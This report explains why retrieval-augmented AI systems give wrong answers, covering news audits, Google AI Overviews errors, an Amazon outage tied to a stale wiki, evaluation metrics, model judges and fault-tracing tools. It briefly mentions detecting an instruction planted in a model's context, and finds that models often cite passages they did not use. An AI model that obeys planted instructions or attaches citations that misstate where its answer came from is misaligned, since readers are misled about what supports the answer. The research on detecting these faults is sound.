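*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest audit of consumer assistants and covers their answers about news. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

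Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three products. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%. The four products had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

Sourcing problems can occur even after a good search, because the category includes answers with no links and answers whose links don't support the claims. The assistants were also asked to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which may have affected which pages they found. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

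Outdated information was one of the most common kinds of factual error. The EBU report gives examples of two causes but does not count them separately. Sometimes the source was old. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. In other cases, the assistant misused a current source. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's second term as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

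The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes the broadcasters' own local questions. On the BBC's portion of the test, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, although the BBC had used paid versions of some products in the first round.

In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*). Other audits suggest that chatbots have since become better at some news questions. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines. They used 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting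 foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

Chatbots still give outdated answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and closely examined the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive political topics. However, the chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, much like the legal tools that relied on decisions from the wrong court.

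### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews appear above its search results, so people may read one without having chosen to use a chatbot. At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested them with 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a public set of difficult factual questions. The Times article, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model.

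Over the same period, the answers became harder to check. The share of correct answers with claims that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi reports that only 39% of the February answers were both correct and fully supported.

Oumi could see only the passages that Google linked, and the model may have received more, so the other 61% may still have been faithful to the retrieved text. The test therefore measures whether a reader can confirm an answer from its links. AI models judged the answers, with people checking a small sample, and Oumi sells tools for building such models. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same result on Google's corrected version. That reply addresses the errors but not whether the questions resemble real searches.

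One of the wrong answers involved a bad source, and another misused a good one. The Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one gave no date, one was vague, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview said there was no record of it, even though it linked to the organization's own list, which includes him.

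### Errors traced to a page

Individual incidents become public when somebody notices an error and thinks it worth reporting. They don't show how often such errors occur, because nobody counts the ones that readers believed. Few readers are in a position to notice an error. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) found that only one in four ChatGPT users report clicking through to links. Companies also rarely publish a trace, the stored record of what each stage received and returned. Most explanations of what went wrong therefore rest on a resemblance between an answer and a page, or on the company's own account.

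Google's AI Overviews told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. According to Google's explanation, *AI Overviews*, few pages seriously discuss eating rocks, and the system had linked to one of the few sites that addressed the topic. The page was satire that a maker of geology software had republished on its website. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some of this advice went back to jokes posted about a decade earlier. On Google's account, the answer about rocks was faithful to its source, but the system had no better page to retrieve and didn't identify the page as satire.

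9to5Google later reported that a search for how much glue to add to pizza again returned the glue advice, this time drawn from news articles about the original mistake. An article that corrects an error usually has to repeat it, so it can match a question about the error better than an ordinary recipe does.

The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain showed how easily someone can produce such an answer on purpose. Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship and listed himself as the top finisher. The Miami Herald article reports that a day later, Google named Germain first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the fake contest. Google responded that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't really make. That is a fair response to this example, but a small company or a little-known person may also have only a few pages written about them.

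### The outdated wiki at Amazon

The clearest documented case of a stale document contributing to a failure in a live system comes from Amazon. In March 2026, after several outages of its shopping site and app, the company published a statement about the causes. According to the statement, one incident involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Laboratory tests also show the risk of stale documents, as a single outdated document often overturned a correct answer.

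Amazon nevertheless says the cause was unrelated to AI. It blames a user error by an engineering team and its own systems for letting the error spread further than it should have, and says none of the incidents involved code written by AI. The Financial Times had reported a larger role for AI. According to Fortune (2026), the newspaper saw two versions of an internal document. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and someone removed that reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools.

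Amazon's statement only partly explains the retrieval failure. The wiki's advice may once have been correct, or the tool may have drawn a wrong conclusion from it, which would be consistent with the word "inferred". Amazon does not say whether a current page existed. If one did, the search should have found it. If not, a better search would have made no difference, and the fault lay in how the company maintained its documents. Amazon also does not say whether the engineer could see how old the page was.

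### Who paid, and who was held responsible

Amazon treated the engineer's decision as the error, although the engineer was relying on a tool the company provided. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. Fortune (2026) had described an internal email, first reported by the Financial Times, about requiring more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false.

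Lawyers also remain responsible for what they take from a tool. Magesh and colleagues explain that professional rules in most US states require lawyers to be competent and to supervise their assistants' work, and that a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. That case didn't involve retrieval, but the duty to check is the same. Lawyers who read every cited decision lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save, while those who don't risk breaching the rules. Vendors have published little to help them decide which answers are safe to trust.

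Companies leave part of the checking to the people who use their consumer products. The small print under each AI Overview tells people to double-check the response. News organizations can also lose trust when an assistant attributes an error to them. In BBC research cited by the EBU, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

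Errors sometimes harm people who never used the product. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google for at least $1.5 million over an AI Overview that falsely identified him as a sex offender. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, concert organizers canceled a performance after seeing the overview. The Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that MacIsaac wants Google held liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the statement, meaning that Google should have expected others to repeat it. The lawsuit is evidence about harm and liability, but it doesn't show whether the search or the model was at fault.

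## How is retrieval quality measured, and what do the scores miss?

The people who run a RAG system, unlike outside auditors, can score the search and the answer separately. They need to do this because one can be good while the other is bad.

### Scoring the search

To score a search, someone first labels which chunks are relevant to each test question. Two common measures are

recall at k = relevant chunks in the top k / all relevant chunks

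precision at k = relevant chunks in the top k / k

Some authors use "recall at k" for a simpler measure, the share of questions with at least one relevant chunk in the top k. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) defines it this way. The two definitions give the same score when each question has exactly one relevant chunk.

Unlike the previous two measures, mean reciprocal rank depends on the order of chunks within the top k. It is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant chunk. A question scores 1 if its first relevant chunk is in first place, and 1/4 if it is in fourth.

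For a question about the online shop's current return period, only the 2026 policy is relevant, and the search ranks it second. Retrieving one chunk gives a recall and precision of 0. Retrieving two gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2. The reciprocal rank over the full list is 1/2.

All of these scores depend on the labels. If the shop's staff had labeled the chunks in 2024 and never updated the labels, the 2023 policy would count as the relevant one, and the search that returns it first would get a perfect score. Matching the answer's text can't replace labels, because short answers such as "5,000" appear in many unrelated chunks. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* therefore counted a chunk as a hit only if it came from the right source.

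A better search score doesn't guarantee better answers. In the same study, the search found the right source for 72.6% of questions when it retrieved two chunks and 83.4% when it retrieved five. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with reference answers, peaked at 0.540 with three chunks and fell to 0.426 with five. The generator was a small, old model that could take only 512 tokens of input, and prompts with five chunks averaged 470, so a current model might not show the same decline.

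### Scoring the answer

Correctness is agreement with the truth, which in practice usually means agreement with a reference answer that a person has written or checked. Faithfulness is agreement with the retrieved context:

faithfulness = claims that the context supports / all claims in the answer

The table shows three possible outcomes for the shop.

| Chunks retrieved | Answer | Recall | Precision | Faithfulness | Correctness |
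|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 days | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 days | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the correctness score differs between the last two rows. In the last row, the 2023 policy is still in the context window and supports "30 days", so a checker that accepts any supporting passage gives the answer full marks.

A system that accurately repeats a stale page gets a perfect faithfulness score. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a tool that screens for breaches of environmental law, acknowledges that a report can count as faithful even when it cites a wrongly retrieved condition. An answer can also be true but unfaithful. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test on scientific questions, GPT-5.5 generally led the official scores, but its citation faithfulness was only 0.417 because it answered mostly from parametric memory. Readers can't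 confirm such answers from the cited sources.

Tools also define faithfulness differently. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, which counts a claim as faithful unless it contradicts the context. Answers written with retrieved passages scored about 0.90, while answers written without any passages scored 0.978, because an empty context can't contradict anything. If a search failed and returned nothing, faithfulness would therefore appear to improve under DeepEval's definition but drop to 0 under the formula above.

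### Ragas, ARES and RAGChecker

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so most evaluation tools use a language model as the judge. *Ragas* (Es, James et al., 2023) introduced a method that needs no reference answers and produces three scores. For the first, a model splits the answer into short statements and checks whether the context supports each one. The other two measure whether the answer addresses the question and how much of the context is needed to answer it. None of the three measures whether the answer is true, so the answer "30 days" would score well on all of them.

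Ragas's faithfulness score picked the same answer as human annotators in 95% of comparisons. The test was fairly easy, since one answer in each pair was written from a Wikipedia page and the other without it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* applied the score to 20 responses to questions that the context only partly covered. All 20 scored below 1, including five the author had judged faultless, because Ragas counts statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Choosing a system by this score could therefore penalize systems that rightly say when they lack information.

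*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) trains small judge models on questions and answers generated from the builder's own documents. It also needs at least five example questions with answers, and about 150 cases labeled by people, which it uses to correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge rates 90% of a large set of answers as faithful. On the labeled cases, it rates 88% as faithful, while people rate 82%. The judge is 6 points too high on those cases, so ARES lowers the estimate to 84% and adds a confidence interval.

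RAGChecker, by Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), needs a reference answer for every question, which lets it separate two kinds of wrong claim. It calls a wrong claim noise sensitivity if a retrieved chunk supports it and hallucination if no chunk does. The shop's "30 days" would count as noise sensitivity. One system built on Llama 3 70B scored 95.9% on faithfulness, but the reference answers supported only 60.6% of its claims. Retrieved chunks supported about nine-tenths of the remaining claims. Some of these may have been true, because RAGChecker counts anything missing from the reference answer as incorrect.

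Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Logs to Faults* that experts have to write the reference answers and repeat the work whenever the documents change. If a reference answer were outdated, RAGChecker would score "30 days" as correct.

### How reliable model judges are

Results from 2026 range from excellent to poor, partly because researchers report agreement in different ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 96% of faithfulness judgments about Romanian text. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, found similar agreement, 90% to 93%, with the smaller GPT-4o mini as the judge. But they also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

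κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa between the judge and the annotators ranged from −0.01 to 0.30 across three document collections. Suppose a judge and a person each accept 96 of 100 statements but never reject the same one. They agree on 92%, yet the judge has found none of the errors that the person found. The study's results were similar, since nearly all the statements were supported and the judge seldom rejected the same ones as the annotators. High agreement on a system that mostly works is therefore weak evidence that a judge can catch the system's failures.

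Tests with more errors are more informative. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one fact in a set of passages, such as a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%, and had models answer from the altered text. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked the answers against the original passages. They flagged 85% of the answers that adopted the false value, and they flagged false values no less often when the same model had written the answer.

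This resembles the stale-document problem, except that Selvam and Ghosh gave the judges the correct passages. A judge that measures faithfulness receives the same passages as the generator, so if those include only the 2023 policy, even a perfect judge would approve "30 days".

Errors that arise naturally seem harder to detect than those written on purpose. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested several detectors and reported F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right. The best detector scored 0.996 on an earlier test set whose wrong answers came from a model told to write them. No detector reached 0.7 on the researchers' own test set, where the errors were natural. A plain model judge using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, did best there, but its F1 fell from 0.71 on short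 contexts to 0.62 on those over 5,000 characters. Individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time.

A judge may not use the reference answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference provided. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The judges relied less on their own knowledge for facts that change quickly, so the problem may be smaller when someone updates a reference answer to match changed facts.

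Scores also depend on which model is the judge. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same 220 answers for faithfulness, and their scores correlated at only 0.44. The paper therefore reports differences and rankings instead of absolute scores. But differences can also depend on the judge. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Llama 3.1 8B by 10 points when Haiku was the judge, but the two tied when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses.

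Faithfulness scores can also be too high to help compare answers. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a live system where human ratings of faithfulness averaged 4.78 out of 5.

### What to record for each answer

Scores on test questions don't show what happened to a particular customer. That requires a trace of each run, which the system has to save at the time because the documents and the index may change before anyone complains. Naveed and colleagues list the inputs and outputs of five stages: rewriting the question, embedding it, retrieving, reranking and generating. A record of these alone would show that the shop's model received the 2023 policy, but might not show that the policy had expired. A fuller trace would contain the following:

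| Record | What it could show in the shop's case |
|---|---|
| The question as typed and as rewritten for the search | Whether the rewriting changed its meaning |
| Identifier and version of each chunk, including those just below the cutoff | The 2026 policy was in second place |
| Document dates, including when each rule starts and stops applying | The 2023 policy had expired |
| Retriever and reranker scores | The margin was only 0.03 |
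| The exact prompt sent to the model | Which policies and instructions the model received |
| Versions of the language model, embedding model and index | Whether the 2026 policy was in the index at that moment |

The exact prompt matters because a program may shorten or drop chunks after the search returns them. Whoever maintains the documents has to supply their dates. Sayyad (2026), in *Companies can build RAG in days*, recommends that teams know where each document came from, when someone last updated it, who owns it and whether a newer policy has replaced it.

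Traces of correct answers are worth keeping too. Naveed and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that correctly explains what "GDPR" stands for even though the search missed the relevant section. The same fault could produce a wrong answer about the company's own procedures.

### Routine checks

Some failures can be detected before they affect a user. When a program indexes a document, it can store a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. Comparing the stored hashes with the current files every night reveals documents that someone has changed without re-indexing, as well as deleted documents that are still in the index.

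A second check lists documents that have passed their end date and have no successor. If a successor exists, the system can remove the old version from searches, but otherwise someone has to decide whether the old rule still applies or whether the chatbot should decline such questions. Many internal pages, perhaps including the wiki page in Amazon's incident, have no end date, so they need an owner and a review date.

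Builders can also watch for shifts in similarity scores. A drop in the average top score may mean that users are asking about subjects the collection doesn't cover, or that an update went wrong, for example by embedding questions with a different model from the one used for the chunks. This check would not catch the shop's error, because the 2023 policy still scored 0.86 after it expired.

A fixed set of test questions can catch that error if each question has an expected chunk as well as an expected answer. The builder reruns the set after every change to the documents, models or settings, and reviews the expected answers whenever a policy changes. Each question needs more than one run, because a single changed answer doesn't prove that the update caused it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports early trials at temperature 0, which should remove most random variation. Results were consistent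 within a day but shifted between days. One test case came out the same way in nine of ten runs, then reversed in all three runs six days later, so the main experiment ran every case five times at the default temperature.

### Privacy of traces

Complete traces are useful for debugging but create a privacy risk, since they contain users' questions and passages from internal documents. The shop's traces might include names, addresses and order numbers, while those of a staff chatbot might include salaries or medical leave. Companies often limit which documents each employee can see, and an engineer who can open every trace can get around those limits. If another company hosts the judge model, that company also receives the questions and passages. When a customer asks the shop to delete their data, the shop may also have to search its traces.

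Each way of reducing the risk makes some errors harder to explain. Masking names and numbers protects users, but it can hide the cause if a mistyped order number made a search fail. Storing document identifiers and versions instead of text keeps passages out of the trace, but engineers can rebuild the prompt only if the company keeps the old versions, with the same access limits. The shop could also delete the full text after a fixed period and keep only the scores. That period would have to be longer than the 30 days its chatbot promised, because a customer might not discover the error until the shop refuses the return.

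## How can a wrong answer be traced to the stage that caused it?

Even with a complete trace of a run, someone still has to work out which stage went wrong. Software engineers call this fault localization. In ordinary software it usually starts from a known failure, such as a failing test. In a RAG system such a failure is often missing, because nobody has the correct answer to a live question and a faulty stage doesn't always make the answer wrong.

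### Why the final answer is a poor guide

Naveed and colleagues ran 300 test questions through five open-source RAG systems and labeled every stage of the resulting 1,500 runs. They counted a stage as faulty if it introduced an error of its own, whether or not the final answer was wrong. At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs (37%), but 202 of those runs still produced a correct answer. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs in which a stage before the generator was faulty.

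A developer who looked only at the answers would have missed more than a third of the faulty runs. One who changed the model or its prompt after every wrong answer would often have been working on the wrong stage. A developer can also blame the search when the model is at fault. In an example from the same paper, an employee asks how many days of parental leave new staff get, and the chatbot replies that the documents don't say. The logs show that the model received the right part of the leave policy and didn't use it, though the reply alone suggests a failed search.

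The 71% doesn't prove that the earlier fault caused each wrong answer, because one run can contain several faults. The generator was most often at fault, in 329 runs, followed by the retriever in 227. The labels also came from language models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined each run using the correct answer and its supporting evidence, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 94% of the stages, but no person checked the labels on the test runs.

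To see how far faults spread, Naveed and colleagues also damaged one stage at a time while the systems were running. The table covers cases where the judges confirmed a fault at the damaged stage.

| Damaged stage | Example of the damage | Confirmed faults | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | Adds a wrong year to the question | 60 | 17 |
| Embedder | Receives a misspelled name | 150 | 19 |
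| Retriever | Does not return the evidence | 50 | 49 |
| Reranker | Ranks the evidence below the cutoff | 29 | 26 |
| Generator | Receives the evidence among passages about similar subjects | 33 | 17 |

The researchers tried to damage 634 runs, but many attempts did no harm, and the judges confirmed a fault at the intended stage in only 345. Losing the evidence nearly always led to a wrong answer, while the systems often recovered from a damaged question.

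### Seven failure points and an order for checking them

In an earlier study, *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) gave developers names for the failures they were looking for. The study drew on three systems the researchers had built, which answered questions about research papers, university courses and biomedicine.

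| Failure point | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Missing content | The documents lack the answer, but the system answers anyway |
| Missed the top ranked documents | The answer is in the collection but ranks too low |
| Not in context | The search returns the answer, but a later step drops it |
| Not extracted | The answer is in the context window, but the model doesn't pick it out |
| Wrong format | The model ignores an instruction to write, say, a table |
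| Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too detailed |
| Incomplete | The answer omits information that was in the window |

The online shop's error belongs in the second row because the 2026 returns policy ranked one place too low. If both policies had reached the window and the model had chosen the old one, the error would belong in the fourth row. The catalogue has no entry for expired documents, so a developer who stopped at "ranked too low" might retrieve more chunks and leave the 2023 policy in the index.

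*RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turns the catalogue into a sequence of automatic checks that gives each wrong answer one label. It uses questions about news articles, with the sentences needed for each answer marked. The program first looks for answers to questions that the collection can't answer, then for output in the wrong format. Next it calculates what share of the marked sentences were among the search's candidates. If fewer than 70% were, the label is "missed the top ranked documents". If at least 70% were but fewer than 70% reached the model, the label is "not in context". If all of them reached the model and the answer is still wrong, the label is "not extracted". A language model sorts the remaining cases.

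The program checks the stages in the order information flows through them, because the model can't use evidence it never received. Each run gets only one label, so if the search missed the evidence and the model also misread the text it did receive, the program reports only the search failure.

Such labels can reveal differences that don't show up in an accuracy score. An expert used RAGExplorer to compare chunks that overlapped their neighbors with chunks that did not, and accuracy was nearly identical. But without overlap, the search found more of the evidence and more often ranked it too low to reach the model. The expert's next step was to add a reranker, which the accuracy scores alone gave no reason to do. The method requires the evidence for each question to be marked, so it works on test questions but not on a customer's question.

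### How RAGLog finds a faulty stage

Naveed and colleagues designed their tool, RAGLog, to work without reference answers. A small program sits between the RAG system and the outside services it uses, and records every request and reply. Rules assign each call to a stage such as embedding or reranking, and a language model classifies calls the rules don't recognize. RAGLog then converts the calls into a common format so the same checks work on different systems.

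Some of the checks are simple rules, such as whether the rewritten question has lost a name or a date. Others use embeddings to compare the question, the chunks and the answer. A small language model, Claude Haiku 5.5 by default, performs five more. One of these lists each piece of information that the question requires and finds where it disappears:

| Where the needed information is | Stage probably at fault |
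|---|---|
| In none of the retrieved chunks | Retriever |
| Only in chunks that the reranker excluded | Reranker |
| In the model's context, but missing or misstated in the answer | Generator |

Finally, a separate classifier for each stage uses the measurements from the whole run to estimate the probability that the stage is faulty. It uses all the measurements because one stage's output often contains evidence about another stage. If the probability passes a threshold, RAGLog flags the stage. The researchers trained the classifiers on 1,000 other labeled runs from the same five systems.

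They scored the results with F1. Here precision P is the share of flagged stages that really were faulty, and recall R is the share of faulty stages that the tool flagged:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

On natural faults, RAGLog had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.78, so its F1 was 2 × 0.68 × 0.78 / 1.46 = 0.73. F1 is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool can't score well by flagging everything or only the most obvious faults.

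For comparison, the researchers gave two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same logs and a written definition of each fault. Claude Code ran on the same model as RAGLog, and Codex ran on the stronger GPT-5.5.

| | Natural faults: precision | Recall | F1 | Injected faults: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Claude Code | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
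| Codex | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The agents were usually right when they flagged a stage, but they missed more than half of the natural faults. The three systems differed most when the final answer was correct. RAGLog identified a faulty stage in 71% of those 202 runs, Claude Code in 29% and Codex in 16%. The three performed similarly on injected faults, where RAGLog's lead over Codex was not statistically significant. Injected faults, such as a wrong year, may be easier to see in a log.

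Part of RAGLog's lead on natural faults may come from its training. The same kind of model judges labeled both its training runs and the test runs, so its classifiers could learn the judges' labeling patterns, while the agents had only the definitions. When the researchers left one system out of training and tested on it, F1 fell to 0.67, still higher than either agent's score. RAGLog also raises more false alarms, flagging about 14% of runs that had no fault. It costs half a cent and takes five seconds per run, which makes it practical to check every answer.

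RAGLog would probably not catch the shop's error. Like a faithfulness judge, it checks only what is in the run, so every stage would look sound unless the chunk's text shows that the policy has expired.

### Diagnosing the returns-policy answer

A developer who knows that an answer is wrong can find the cause by changing one thing, keeping the rest the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. RAGExplorer lets the user remove or swap a chunk and regenerate the answer. If removing a chunk makes a wrong answer right, that is evidence that the chunk caused the error.

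The shop's developer can do the same by hand, running each test several times with the model version, prompt and settings from the trace. The shop and the results below are invented.

| Test | Result | What it implies | What another result would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask with no retrieved text | Guesses that vary | The model has no fixed answer in parametric memory | A steady "30 days" would mean that memory could have supplied the answer |
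| Supply the 2026 policy by hand | "14 days" | The model can use the right document, so the fault arose earlier | "30 days" would point to the model, the prompt or unclear wording in the policy |
| Delete the 2023 policy from the index and search again | "14 days" | The old policy was keeping the new one out of the window | "30 days" would suggest that another page repeats the old rule |
| Restore the 2023 policy alone, with no earlier messages or notes | "30 days" | This chunk is enough to cause the error | Any other answer would mean that something else in the window contributed |

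The first test needs a different prompt. If the usual prompt tells the model to answer only from the retrieved passages, the model may decline, which reveals nothing about its memory. Even if the model consistently answers "30 days", that wouldn't show that the original answer came from memory, because a model may know a fact and still take it from the passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found 220 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B could produce an answer's key value without any passages. When they changed the value in the passages, the model's answer changed to match in 191 of those cases.

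The third test deletes the old policy from the index rather than from the prompt. The shop retrieves only one chunk, so removing it from the prompt would leave the context empty and repeat the first test. Removing it from the index makes the search retrieve the next-ranked chunk, as it would have done without the old policy.

Editing the value is often more informative than deleting the chunk. The developer can change "30 days" to "35 days" in the 2023 policy and ask again. If the chatbot now answers "35 days", it took the number from that chunk, but if it still answers "30 days", the number came from somewhere else. Abbas and colleagues tested six open models this way and learned that the edit has to cover every copy of the value. At first they changed the text of passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This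 roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.

The new value should also be plausible. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. This fits the earlier finding that models adopt slightly wrong values more readily than wildly wrong ones.

In the shop's case, the four tests show that the model works and that the search ranked an expired policy above the current one. They don't show who should fix the problem, because the fault could lie with the retriever's ranking or with whoever left the expired policy in the index.

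### Deleting passages automatically

Testing chunks by hand is practical with three chunks but not with a hundred sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *ContextCite* and named the task context attribution, which means finding the parts of the context that led a model to produce a particular statement. Searching for passages that support the statement is a different task, and it would miss a passage that the model misread, because that passage caused the false statement without supporting it.

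The direct method, called leave-one-out, deletes one source at a time:

effect of source i = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all sources except i)

A large effect means that the answer becomes much less probable without that source. For each source removed, the model only calculates how probable the original answer would have been, rather than writing a new one. Even so, a context of 98 sentences needs 98 extra calculations.

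ContextCite deletes a random selection of sentences instead, repeats this with other selections, and fits a simple formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was deleted. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which makes sense because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

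ContextCite can also help find planted text. In tests with an instruction hidden in the context, it ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It could do the same for a sentence that is merely outdated, though a person would still have to recognize that it is out of date.

Deleting one chunk at a time is less informative when the evidence is repeated. Suppose two chunks give the return period as 30 days. Deleting either one changes little because the other still supports the answer, so leave-one-out scores both near zero. ContextCite's random deletion removes both chunks in about a quarter of the trials, and the answer's probability then drops, so the method can give each chunk some of the credit.

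Later methods aim to make attribution cheaper or more reliable. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also builds a simple stand-in that predicts the effects of deletions, and draws on the model's attention to do so. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, return to leave-one-out and estimate all its effects at once. They gradually fade parts of the prompt instead of deleting them, and measure how the output responds. For an error of about ε, the number of model runs grows in proportion to

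√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The number of runs this method needs for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better. The guarantee assumes that the model responds smoothly as parts of the prompt fade. Their experiments support this assumption, but they used a model with only about a billion weights. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a builder using a closed model doesn't have.

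Attribution may not show whether an answer came from the context or from parametric memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that a statement recalled from training would not be attributed to any source. Abbas and colleagues tested this by editing values to determine where each answer came from, then checking whether ContextCite's scores agreed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores separated answers from memory and answers from context no better than chance (0.507, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), although only 35 of the answers came from memory.

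This is likely because deletion measures how much a passage adds to an answer's probability. If the model can produce the answer from its training, or another passage repeats it, deleting the passage hardly lowers the probability, even when the model copied the answer from that passage.

A citation does not prove that an answer came from the cited passage either. Across the six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that Abbas and colleagues could classify came from the model's memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers still carried a citation. A developer who followed such a citation would inspect a passage that had no part in the answer.

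### When the model chooses its own searches

In the shop's pipeline, the developer can replace a chunk and run the last stage again. Agentic retrieval is harder to diagnose because each search depends on what the previous ones found. A wrong result from the first search can lead the model to search for the wrong thing next, and the error may not show until the end. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for diagnosing and repairing such runs, classifies some failed searches as reasoning errors because the search tool worked but the model's query was about the wrong person or thing.

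In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) built a test called AgenticRAG-FP to measure how well a fault can be located after the agent has reacted to it. They let an agent run up to a chosen step, altered a fact in the evidence it had found at that step, and let it continue. Because they had planted the fault, they knew which step a correct diagnosis should name.

One question asked who was president of a country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. Normally the agent found that Husodo was born in Indonesia, that the other country was East Timor, and that its president was Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with an unrelated name, "Chris Harrison", in the evidence from the second step. The agent kept searching and finally replied that the president's name was not provided.

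They compared four ways of locating the fault:

- A coverage check, adapted from Doctor-RAG, blames the earliest step whose evidence contains too little of the correct final answer.
- A model judge reads the whole trace and names the step where the agent first went wrong.
- A repair test runs one step's search again on clean documents, keeps the later steps as they were, and sees whether the answer becomes correct.
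- A fuller repair test also makes the agent redo all the later steps.

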